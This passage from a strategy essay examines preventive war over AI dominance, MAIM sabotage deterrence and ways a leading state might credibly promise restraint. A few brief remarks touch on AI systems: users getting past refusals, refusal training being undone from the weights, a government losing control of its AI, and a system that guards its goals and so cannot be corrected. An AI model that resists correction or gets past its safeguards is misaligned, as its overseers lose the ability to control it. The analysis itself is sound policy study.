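A rival may not trust any of these restraints, and by the time it found out whether they were real, it might be unable to resist. If it expects the leader to disarm it within a few years, it has a reason to act while its weapons still work and the leader's project is unfinished. So fear of being disarmed can start a war even if the leader never meant to disarm anyone, or would have failed if it had tried.

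The rival could also accept the leader's dominance and hope for decent treatment, or try to catch up, as the Soviet Union did after 1945. Most recent writing on this choice assumes that the United States leads in AI and China has to respond, but the same reasoning would apply if China led.

### When a frightened rival should act

Let *p* be the probability that the leader will disarm the rival and then abuse its power, *L* the rival's loss if that happens, and *C* the expected cost of acting first, including the risk of war. If acting would remove the danger completely, the rival should act when

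*p* × *L* > *C*.

A real attack would probably remove only part of the danger, because the leader could rebuild. If the attack removes a share *s* of the danger, the rival should act only when *p* is greater than *C* / (*s* × *L*).

Suppose the harm to the rival would be 100 from losing its independence and 1,000 from a nuclear war, and that acting would do it no other harm. The probabilities and shares below are invented, but they show why a rival might be willing to take some kinds of action and not others.

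| What the rival does | Chance of nuclear war | Expected cost | Share of the danger removed | Better than doing nothing if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on AI projects | 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Secret sabotage of data centres | 0.5% | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 3% | 30 | 50% | 60% |

The rival calculates *p* by multiplying the chance that the leader will become able to disarm it by the chance that the leader would then abuse that ability. If the rival is sure of both, even missile strikes are worthwhile. If it thinks each is 70% likely, *p* is 49%, so it might sabotage data centres but wouldn't fire missiles at them. If it doubted only one, *p* would be 70%, which is still above the threshold for missiles. So moderate doubts about both the leader's abilities and its intentions may keep rivals peaceful, even if neither doubt would be enough by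 itself.

The reader who disagreed with Delaney put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%. In this example, a rival that shared that view wouldn't find even cyberattacks worthwhile, no matter how badly it thought the leader would behave.

A rival that trusts the leader's government could still fear that the government will lose control of its AI. If the rival thought this had a 20% chance of happening and would be as bad as losing its independence, cyberattacks would be worthwhile even against a leader with perfect intentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the leader's allies would have the same worry.

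A RAND report quoted at length in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) explains preventive attacks using four similar variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The report concludes that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they thought both that they were about to be at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and that force could prevent this without causing a general war.

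### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that major powers will act before a rival's lead becomes decisive. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone, so its rivals would fear for their survival either way. They couldn't rely on its promises, but they could damage its AI projects. The paper predicts that they will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that the threat of sabotage will deter such bids. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

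In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never finds out who sabotaged its project.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) lists the possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through killing researchers and firing conventional missiles, to using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM want states to begin with the milder attacks, which would also serve as warnings. They suggest acting when a rival starts an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human researchers.

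The claim that AI projects are easy to damage has some support. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced ones need data centres that are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, the supply chains for their chips are fragile, and security at most AI companies is poor. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither of those countries has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war, so the bombing is weak evidence of whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas.

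### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the threat to attack a rival's AI program isn't credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he draws on an earlier essay he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that either government's intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. If one side finished its superintelligence before the other attacked, it might be able to prevent the attack.

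Rehman and his colleagues also point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme to avoid sabotage as it would if the programme were sabotaged. If it would lose 50 either way, it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. The threat deters it only if it would lose a lot more from an attack than the programme itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Protecting its data centres would use money the state could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid provoking anyone. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a state down, but in making it they concede that the state might not be deterred.

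They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is partly right, since China would worry about a secret American project even if no one had written a theory about sabotaging it. But Mazarr mainly objects to turning the threat of sabotage into a policy. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first successfully and to keep watching for a reason to do so. Mazarr and his colleagues expect the result to be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

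The two camps therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to harden them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to spread its data centres out, hide them and defend them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. In the example, missile strikes remove 50% of the danger. If better protection cut that to 20%, strikes would never be worthwhile, even for a rival that was certain it would be disarmed and abused. But the protection would take years to build, and a rival that saw it going up might attack before it was finished.

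### Why racing might be self-defeating

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will be able to dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow. They also assume that states care mostly about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do, because otherwise states would have no reason to race.

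If all this is true, America's rivals should see an American project as a threat to their existence and consider attacking it. Katzke and Futerman find only three reasons they might not. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that states understand it. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could easily lose it.

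A rival might also hope to keep the war small. It would have to destroy only enough to wipe out America's lead, and the United States would have reasons not to respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the option of a cyberattack or conventional strike could make an attack more likely, because such attacks seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

They argue that the speed of progress creates a second problem. If superintelligence improved a country's military gradually, other countries could keep up or interfere, and no one would gain a decisive advantage. If the improvement were sudden, the advantage might be decisive, but people would have the least time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. Even if it were perfectly obedient, it would give the few people in charge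 so much power that American democracy might not survive.

These are good reasons to think racing is dangerous, but a government could accept all of them and still race because it thought losing would be worse. Katzke and Futerman answer that states face a *trust dilemma*, not a *prisoner's dilemma*. The table gives one possible set of payoffs to a state in each dilemma, where 4 is the best outcome.

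| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, but in the trust dilemma it is better only if the rival races too. With these numbers, a state in the trust dilemma should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. If holding back while the rival races were worth −10 instead of 1, the state would have to be more than 92% sure. So two governments that both wanted to avoid a race could still end up in one.

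The game that states are playing depends on whether they prefer winning the race alone to having no race. A president who thinks that American companies can control their AI, and that China is bluffing about sabotage, will probably prefer winning. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after the more pessimistic game, in which each state has this preference. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large those dangers are.

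States in a trust dilemma could hold back if each could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection. They think civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. Their description seems closer to how AI is developing, since private companies build the most advanced systems and sell them to the public.

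### What China would have to believe

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely MAIM is to slow down American AI. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect the Communist Party to fall, or China to stop being a great power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

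Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens. On the same numbers, there is a 17% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down. This wouldn't necessarily mean war, because the United States could move its AI research into better-protected data centres and carry on. But if even a small fraction of these cases led to nuclear war, the risk would be serious.

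#### Would it expect to lose its power?

China has a strong reason to follow American AI, and Delaney doubts that American companies could keep their progress secret from China. But knowing what a system can do in a laboratory is much easier than predicting how it will affect the balance of power. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model.

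Even if the United States became able to defeat China, doing so might not be worth what it would lose. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an *overwhelming* one, which would let its holder get what it wanted while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might still lose some cities, give up trade, or divert resources from a rapidly growing economy. Chinese leaders who understood this would have some reason to expect restraint, though perhaps not enough to risk their government's survival on it.

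#### Could it tell in time?

If AI progress took off within days, China might not notice until it was too late. If it took decades, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China. Delaney thinks the most likely case is in between, with months or years of rapid progress that China could detect.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is less optimistic, partly because algorithms are much harder to observe than data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which it had built with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed. The United States might also wrongly think China was racing to superintelligence if, for example, China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service.

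Suppose only 5% of the projects that worry a government are real attempts at dominance. Its spies raise the alarm for 90% of the real attempts, but also for 20% of the harmless projects. After an alarm, the chance that the project is a real attempt is only about 19%. In the earlier example, a 19% chance could justify a cyberattack but not missile strikes, even if the government were sure that a real attempt would succeed and that the winner would abuse its power.

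Each government must also consider what the other believes. If American officials think China is about to attack because it has misread an American project, they have a reason to attack first. Chinese officials can anticipate this, so a misunderstanding could make both sides more likely to attack even if neither country's project was a bid for dominance.

#### Would it run the risk of war?

Governments will usually take large risks to avoid being overthrown, and China might doubt any American promise not to interfere. But China would also fear retaliation, and Delaney notes that rivals with nuclear weapons have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. The United States could make the decision harder by adding computing power gradually, so China never saw an obvious moment to act.

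Supporters of MAIM reply that a threat can be vague and still work. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nothing would. A war over Taiwan could also make attacks on American data centres seem much less extreme, since China and the United States would already be fighting.

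Delaney treats his three estimates as largely independent when he multiplies them, but he also notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. So evidence that the United States wouldn't back down should lower both of his last two estimates. That evidence would make MAIM less likely to slow American AI, but its effect on the risk of war is less clear, because a Chinese attack might become less likely but more dangerous.

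### If progress is gradual or hard to read

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from thousands of small advances, with AI becoming extremely good at some things years before others. If he is right, there would be no single moment after which a rival could no longer resist, so it would be under less pressure to attack. In the RAND collection, James Fearon doubts that AI will allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, such a power would also have less reason to attack.

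But as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, rivals act on what they believe, whether or not such a strike is possible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of human-level AI. Participants who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Clark concludes from the RAND report on preventive attacks that teaching leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to start a war over it.

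Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Matthew Fuhrmann, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how advanced anyone else is. In her chapter of the collection, she points to the years 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster progress could be safer if governments could see enough of it to form similar expectations. Advanced AI might then help them predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

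Mazarr and Kreps could be describing the same slow transition and disagreeing about its effects. Gradual progress makes a disarming strike less likely in any given year, but it also gives governments more years to make a mistake. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 2% a year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be 33%. A faster transition, with a 5% chance each year for three years, would carry a 14% chance.

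However, Kreps's proposal needs progress to be both fast and visible, and competition encourages secrecy. She acknowledges that a state that revealed its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival didn't. Fast progress could also cause the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model. And the ambiguous period may be much shorter than Kreps assumed. She expected full human-level AI to take 15 to 30 years, while Miles Brundage predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

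Several RAND researchers think war is unlikely in any case. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues argue this in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article summarised by RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025) also conclude that preventive war is unlikely in a longer analysis, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This makes sense if leaders would attack only if they expected a huge shift in power, feared what their rival would do with it, and believed a strike would work without causing a disaster. They may well doubt at least one of these.

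Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop someone else from getting one. This may be because a state with such AI has seen what it can do and may have new weapons to attack with, whereas a state without it has to guess at its capabilities. So a war over AI might begin with the leader destroying a rival's laboratories before the rival had decided whether to attack.

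### Rivals that can catch up and rivals that can't

China has less reason to attack than a country with no hope of competing, because it has a strong AI industry and might be able to copy American advances or steal the models themselves. In the earlier example, a rival that thought it had a 50% chance of keeping up, and was certain of being disarmed and abused if it didn't, would have a *p* of 50%. It might sabotage American data centres, but it wouldn't fire missiles at them. It would also have valuable data centres of its own that the United States could destroy in return.

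This restraint could disappear if China started to lose the race. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might stop China from competing even if it stole the best American models. If its estimated chance of keeping up fell from 50% to 30%, *p* would rise to 70%, which is enough to justify missile strikes in the example. American policies that widen the lead, such as limits on chip exports, could therefore make an attack more likely.

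A rival that still hopes to catch up may also take more risks with its own AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both Washington and Beijing know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Each might then launch an unfinished system, which could be as dangerous for everyone as an attack.

Russia has little chance of competing in AI, so its options are worse. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia's large nuclear arsenal gives it more time. But attacking only American projects could leave China in the lead, so Russia might have to attack both countries to make itself safe. It might do better to seek protection or help with AI from China, even though it would then depend on China.

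Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI. They could do very little to stop a superpower's AI programme, and the superpower could punish them severely for trying. They would probably submit even if they expected bad treatment, and they would have a reason to do so early, while the superpower still wanted allies and might offer something in return.

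## Can it credibly promise not to abuse a disarmed rival?

A country that gives up its weapons has to trust the state that demanded them. Rome promised the Carthaginians their freedom, took their weapons, and then destroyed their city. A superior state might sincerely intend to treat its rival better, but a dishonest one would make the same promise, so the rival needs some other reason to believe it.

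Patell and Guest look for such reasons in the case of the United States. They consider a rival that still has its weapons and may attack before American AI becomes overwhelming. A rival deciding whether to disarm has a similar worry, that the United States would threaten its survival once it could do so safely. Their proposals cover only survival, so the United States could keep its promise and still bully a disarmed country over trade or borders.

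### Why an ordinary promise isn't enough

Governments often keep promises because breaking them would lose them trade, allies or reputation. Patell and Guest argue that a state with a decisive advantage may outgrow such penalties, and call this the *power shift problem*. AI that made the United States militarily dominant might also make it far richer. If its economy grew tenfold, a fine that seems crippling now would take a tenth as large a share of its income. The countries meant to impose the fine might also be too weak to collect it. Delaney likewise argues that nobody can hold a state with a decisive advantage to treaties it signed before gaining that advantage.

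The *type shift problem* is that the people who make a promise may change their minds or leave office. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals can't learn much from how officials behaved with less. Rivals may therefore assume that they would be abused once disarmed.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival should accept. Suppose the rival would lose 30 by fighting a preventive war and 100 by losing its independence. Even if it is sure the present American government is restrained, it should hold back only while the chance of a later government turning aggressive is below 30/100, or 30%. If each new leader has a 10% chance of being willing to attack, as in an earlier example, the chance that at least one of them will be passes 30% with the fourth leader.

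This calculation assumes that an aggressive leader would attack. A penalty large enough to deter even that leader would solve both problems, because it would then matter little who was in charge. It could still fail if a future leader wanted dominance more than the penalty's designers had expected.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements credible. They can *tie their hands*, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, or *sink costs*, by spending heavily up front. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more by classifying signals according to when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later.

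| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge, with disgrace for breaking it |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A large research project on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Paying to continue that research every year |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | A deposit that the state forfeits if it attacks |

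Patell and Guest show that an aggressive state would pay more for peace than a peaceful one, because it has more to gain from keeping its rival quiet until it is ready. In the first bargaining example, the disarmament deal was worth 75 to the leader and war was worth 60, so a leader that meant to keep the deal would pay up to 15 to make it possible. A leader that meant to break the deal would gain another 23, for a total of 98, so it would pay up to 38. The rival learns nothing from a payment of up to 15, since either leader would make it. A payment of 20 should alarm the rival, since only a leader planning to cheat would pay that much.

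Instalment costs have the same flaw. Quek points out that they can also create a new commitment problem, because the state may stop paying. Quek's main example is the nuclear weapons that the United States stores in Europe, at roughly $260 million a year for each base, to show that it will defend its allies. Allies can believe the payments will continue partly because the United States has kept them up for decades. A rival asked to disarm within a year or two couldn't wait that long to see whether the state kept paying.

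In principle, a state could make its promise credible by tying its hands, that is, by exposing itself to a penalty for breaking it. In Patell and Guest's model, both restrained and aggressive states keep the promise if that penalty is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from dominance. The usual penalty is public anger, which probably isn't large enough. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the voters benefit. Foreign governments would have less power to punish a broken promise. The United States might still prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but its rivals would have to guess how strong that preference is.

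A reputation for restraint would help make such a promise credible, but it is easy to lose. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the same week the two countries had held talks.

Reducible costs need to be just as large, but they don't depend on anyone getting angry. The state hands over money or property in advance and gets it back only if it behaves well. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high. Quek focused mainly on states trying to show that they would fight, so the result may not apply to promises of restraint.

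None of these costs normally lets a rival tell the two kinds of state apart. The model has an exception when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than gain an advantage and leave it unused, perhaps because it expects someone to overtake it. If the tied-hands or reducible cost were large enough, this state would refuse to make the promise, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive. The rival would learn this too late to prevent a war, but it would not disarm by mistake.

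Real leaders may not reason like the states in these models. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied-hands and sunk-cost signals affected their judgments of another country's resolve. How believable the politicians found a signal depended on their own views about foreign policy. A gesture that has no value as a signal in theory might therefore reassure some Chinese leaders but not others.

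### Why strong threats make for weak promises

A demand for disarmament includes both a threat and a promise not to attack the rival if it disarms. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, Reid Pauly (2025) argues that governments concentrate on the threat and neglect the promise. American national security strategies since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Estimates of how often American threats have succeeded range from only 18% to 31%.

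Anything a state does to make its threat more believable, such as moving forces into position, also makes it look more likely to attack whether or not its rival complies. Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma*. The problem is extreme for a state with decisive superiority, because its rival has no doubt that it can attack and little reason to think that complying will prevent an attack.

Adding demands as the other side gives way makes such a promise less credible. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, describes how Japan offered concessions in August 1941 to end the American oil embargo. President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions, and in November, when Japan was again ready to compromise, he added another ten. Japanese leaders decided that nothing would satisfy him and attacked Pearl Harbor. Pauly acknowledges that they also had other reasons for war.

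The same chapter argues that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more than his secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Most historians give the secret offer more weight. If Pauly is right, the crisis is an encouraging example of a superpower giving up weapons in return for a promise. But the Soviet Union gave up only the missiles in Cuba and could still retaliate if Kennedy broke his word.

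The promise doesn't have to be perfect. Pauly notes that countries accept a greater risk of betrayal when the alternative is worse. But they always need some assurance, and even Libya's Gaddafi responded to the invasion of Iraq by asking for more assurance.

### Removing the ability to break the promise

The United States could also try to make itself unable to abuse its power, an approach Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing entirely new weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, whoever gives the order. If this worked and the rival knew it, the president's character and how much the United States could gain from abuse would no longer matter.

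Nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and users still get AI systems to do things the developers tried to forbid. A system's owner, who is the rival's main worry here, can do this even more easily, because anyone with access to the weights (the numbers that determine how the system behaves) can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse.

The rival would also have to check that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there aren't any others. Inspecting the known systems could show the rival how to build better AI of its own, which the United States would be reluctant to allow. Checking for others might mean tracking most of the large computers in the United States.

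Even a system that refused to design weapons could help the military indirectly. It might discover a new material or make factories far more productive, and people could then use these advances to build weapons. A guarantee strict enough to prevent this would also block a great deal of ordinary science.

AI systems help to build their successors, so for the guarantee to last, each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same limits. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and possibly dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and they couldn't if it permanently protected those goals. Someone could also use the same method to lock in worse principles than respect for sovereignty.

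Delaney hopes that AI might also improve lie detection enough for leaders to prove that they mean to follow a treaty. This could help show what the current leader intends, but not what the next one will intend. The rival would also have to believe that a country with much better AI couldn't fool the lie detector.

### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest suggest starting with weaker measures and combining them. One is to write respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers say how an AI system should behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the United Nations Charter. The government could add rules about who may use a version without these limits, and require a public process for changing them.

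Special hardware might also prevent AI chips from running systems with certain abilities. Its designers think it could take several years to develop, and it wouldn't stop useful science from being turned into weapons.

Other measures would make it harder for a president to act alone. The Pentagon can restrict information about its most secret weapons programmes to a handful of members of Congress, and it could give up this power for weapons designed with AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill would have required consultation about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might exclude an automated first strike that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, because a president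 can keep most of its members uninformed about a secret operation almost indefinitely.

The United States could appoint officials known for restraint and hold regular talks with its rivals. Assurances are easy to give, but frequent talks would at least provide rivals with newer evidence about American aims, which helps a little with the type shift problem. Trying to reassure rivals also carries some danger, because a government that suddenly announced strict rules for AI-designed superweapons might convince them that it was about to have some.

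Most of these measures would slow a president down or make a change of policy visible, rather than prevent an attack. Delay and warning are useful to a rival that still has weapons. For example, China could put its submarines to sea if the United States removed sovereignty from its public specifications. If China were disarmed, it could do very little in response to the same warning.

### Deposits, shields and kill switches

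Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. All of them would have to work against a state assumed to be far more capable than anyone else.

The simplest way to make the promise credible is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. If the deposit came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and then attack. AI chips might avoid this problem. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

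The deposit would have to be worth as much as dominance, which is probably more than any government would put up. Its value might also need to grow with the economy. The paper suggests using famous historical artefacts, which wouldn't become more plentiful as AI made the country richer. The United States could try to take its chips back by force, but it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time.

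*Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s, are weapons that can only defend. A missile might be designed to arm itself only after detecting an enemy attack, or to switch itself off if it entered the rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised people from using them, but these don't restrain the state as a whole.

Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and the United States couldn't remove the limits. The missile would also have to distinguish a real attack from a fake one. An American government that wanted to strike first could try to fake an attack to unlock its own weapons, while an enemy could try to hide a real attack to keep those weapons locked. A limit on where a weapon can go is easier to enforce, because the weapon has to measure only its own position.

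The leader could also give the disarmed country purely defensive weapons, which would restore some of its ability to protect itself without letting it threaten anyone. But the country would be relying on equipment designed by the state it feared, and couldn't easily rule out a hidden way to turn that equipment off.

Under *automatic degradation*, an American first strike would trigger damage to something the United States valued, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. The rival wouldn't need to retaliate. But it would have a strong reason to fake evidence of a first strike, and triggering the system by mistake could cripple American defences. The United States might also build new data centres without the power cutoff.

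Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a party to the agreement complained and the Security Council didn't vote to stop them. But this penalty could fall only on Iran, which makes the precedent less encouraging. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it faced no automatic penalty. Dominant states have usually been able to secure such one-sided terms.

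### How the United States bound itself after 1945

The United States accepted some limits on its power after the Second World War. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build a lasting order that they are willing to accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It can do this by joining institutions that "limit the returns to power", so that a state that loses one dispute doesn't lose everything.

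After 1945 the United States helped create NATO, the United Nations and several economic institutions. Its allies agreed to follow its lead in return for protection and a say in its decisions. Foreign governments could also lobby in Washington and watch most policies being made, so American actions rarely took them completely by surprise.

However, this worked best where the United States needed something. *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) compares Europe with East Asia. The United States wanted Western Europe to unite, stay democratic and resist communism, which it couldn't achieve by force alone, so it accepted a joint alliance with shared rules. It was more dominant in East Asia and wanted less from the region, so it made separate agreements with individual countries there and kept more freedom to act. A joint alliance was also harder to build in East Asia because the region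 lacked a group of countries of similar size. Ikenberry describes the actual restraints on American policy as minimal even in Europe.

The two works seem to disagree about whether a bigger lead makes binding more likely. *After Victory* predicts that it does, because a very strong state can give up more and weaker states have more to fear. The later article finds that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States needed less help and had more reason to make separate deals or act alone. Both can be right, because a large lead makes limits on the leader more valuable to other states but also lets the leader do without their agreement.

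Ikenberry still thought in 2005 that the United States had good reasons to support shared rules, partly because it would want their protection after China and India had grown stronger. Only officials who expected American dominance to last forever would have no use for this protection. Patell and Guest define a decisive advantage roughly as permanent dominance, so a state that had one would lack an important motive to accept such rules.

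It also matters that the United States made these bargains mostly with its allies. Ikenberry does argue that Western institutions helped reassure Soviet leaders, who let a united Germany join NATO because they thought the West was unlikely to take advantage of them. But the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so its leaders did not have to trust the West with their country's survival.

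In Ikenberry's account, democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states because their politics are more open and their institutions harder to ignore. An attempt at a general security guarantee in 1815 failed mainly because the states involved couldn't make binding commitments. The clearest example was Russia under Tsar Alexander, whose diplomacy was personal and eccentric. So if China gained a decisive lead, its promises might be even harder to believe than American ones. But Pauly suggests studying whether regular elections make a democracy's promises less believable, since the next government may not want to keep them.

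### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest think the United States would find it very hard to make a believable promise if rivals were certain that it was about to gain a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. They are more hopeful about the real world, where rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to gaining one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to last only until then.

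Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 60% chance that it would then abuse it. China would then put the danger at 21%. In the previous section's example, that was enough to justify cyberattacks on American AI projects, for which the threshold was 10%, but not physical sabotage. To remove the motive for cyberattacks too, the United States would have to lower China's estimate of abuse from 60% to about 29%, or to 10% if China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it. If AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, the danger at any one time would be smaller and modest reassurances would be more useful.

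These doubts help prevent an attack, but they don't help much with disarmament. Once China had given up its weapons, it could no longer hope that the United States would fail to gain an advantage over it, and its only protection would be American intentions.

The less China had to fear from refusing to disarm, the more it would need to trust those intentions before agreeing. In the first bargaining example, a rival that expected the leader to attack was better off disarming as long as the chance of betrayal was below 60%. But a rival with nuclear weapons that the leader couldn't reliably destroy expected to get 80 by waiting. Even if the leader offered it 90 to disarm, it should accept only if it thought the chance of betrayal was below 11%. The leader would also do better by waiting than by offering that much.

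### Would disarming in steps help?

A rival could give up a few weapons at a time and see how the leader behaved. Pauly's cases suggest that this works better if each concession brings its own reward. White-ruled South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about nuclear weapons. By contrast, American negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions on Iran from those over its missiles and foreign policy before Iran accepted the 2015 agreement.

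Moving in small steps also limits how much the rival loses if the leader cheats early. But a patient leader that planned to cheat would keep every promise until the rival was helpless, for the same reason that an aggressive state would accept sunk costs. The leader's good behaviour while the rival can still retaliate is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once the rival can't.

The rival's ability to retaliate also shrinks unevenly as it disarms. In an earlier example, the leader could credibly threaten to attack only if it was more than 97% sure of escaping retaliation. If the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher, a rival with 100 launchers could give up 96 of them and still deter an attack, but it couldn't give up 97. This assumes that one surviving launcher could do as much damage as several, which favors the rival. A rival might therefore agree to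 very large cuts without much trust in the leader, then refuse to give up its last few weapons almost regardless of what it was offered.

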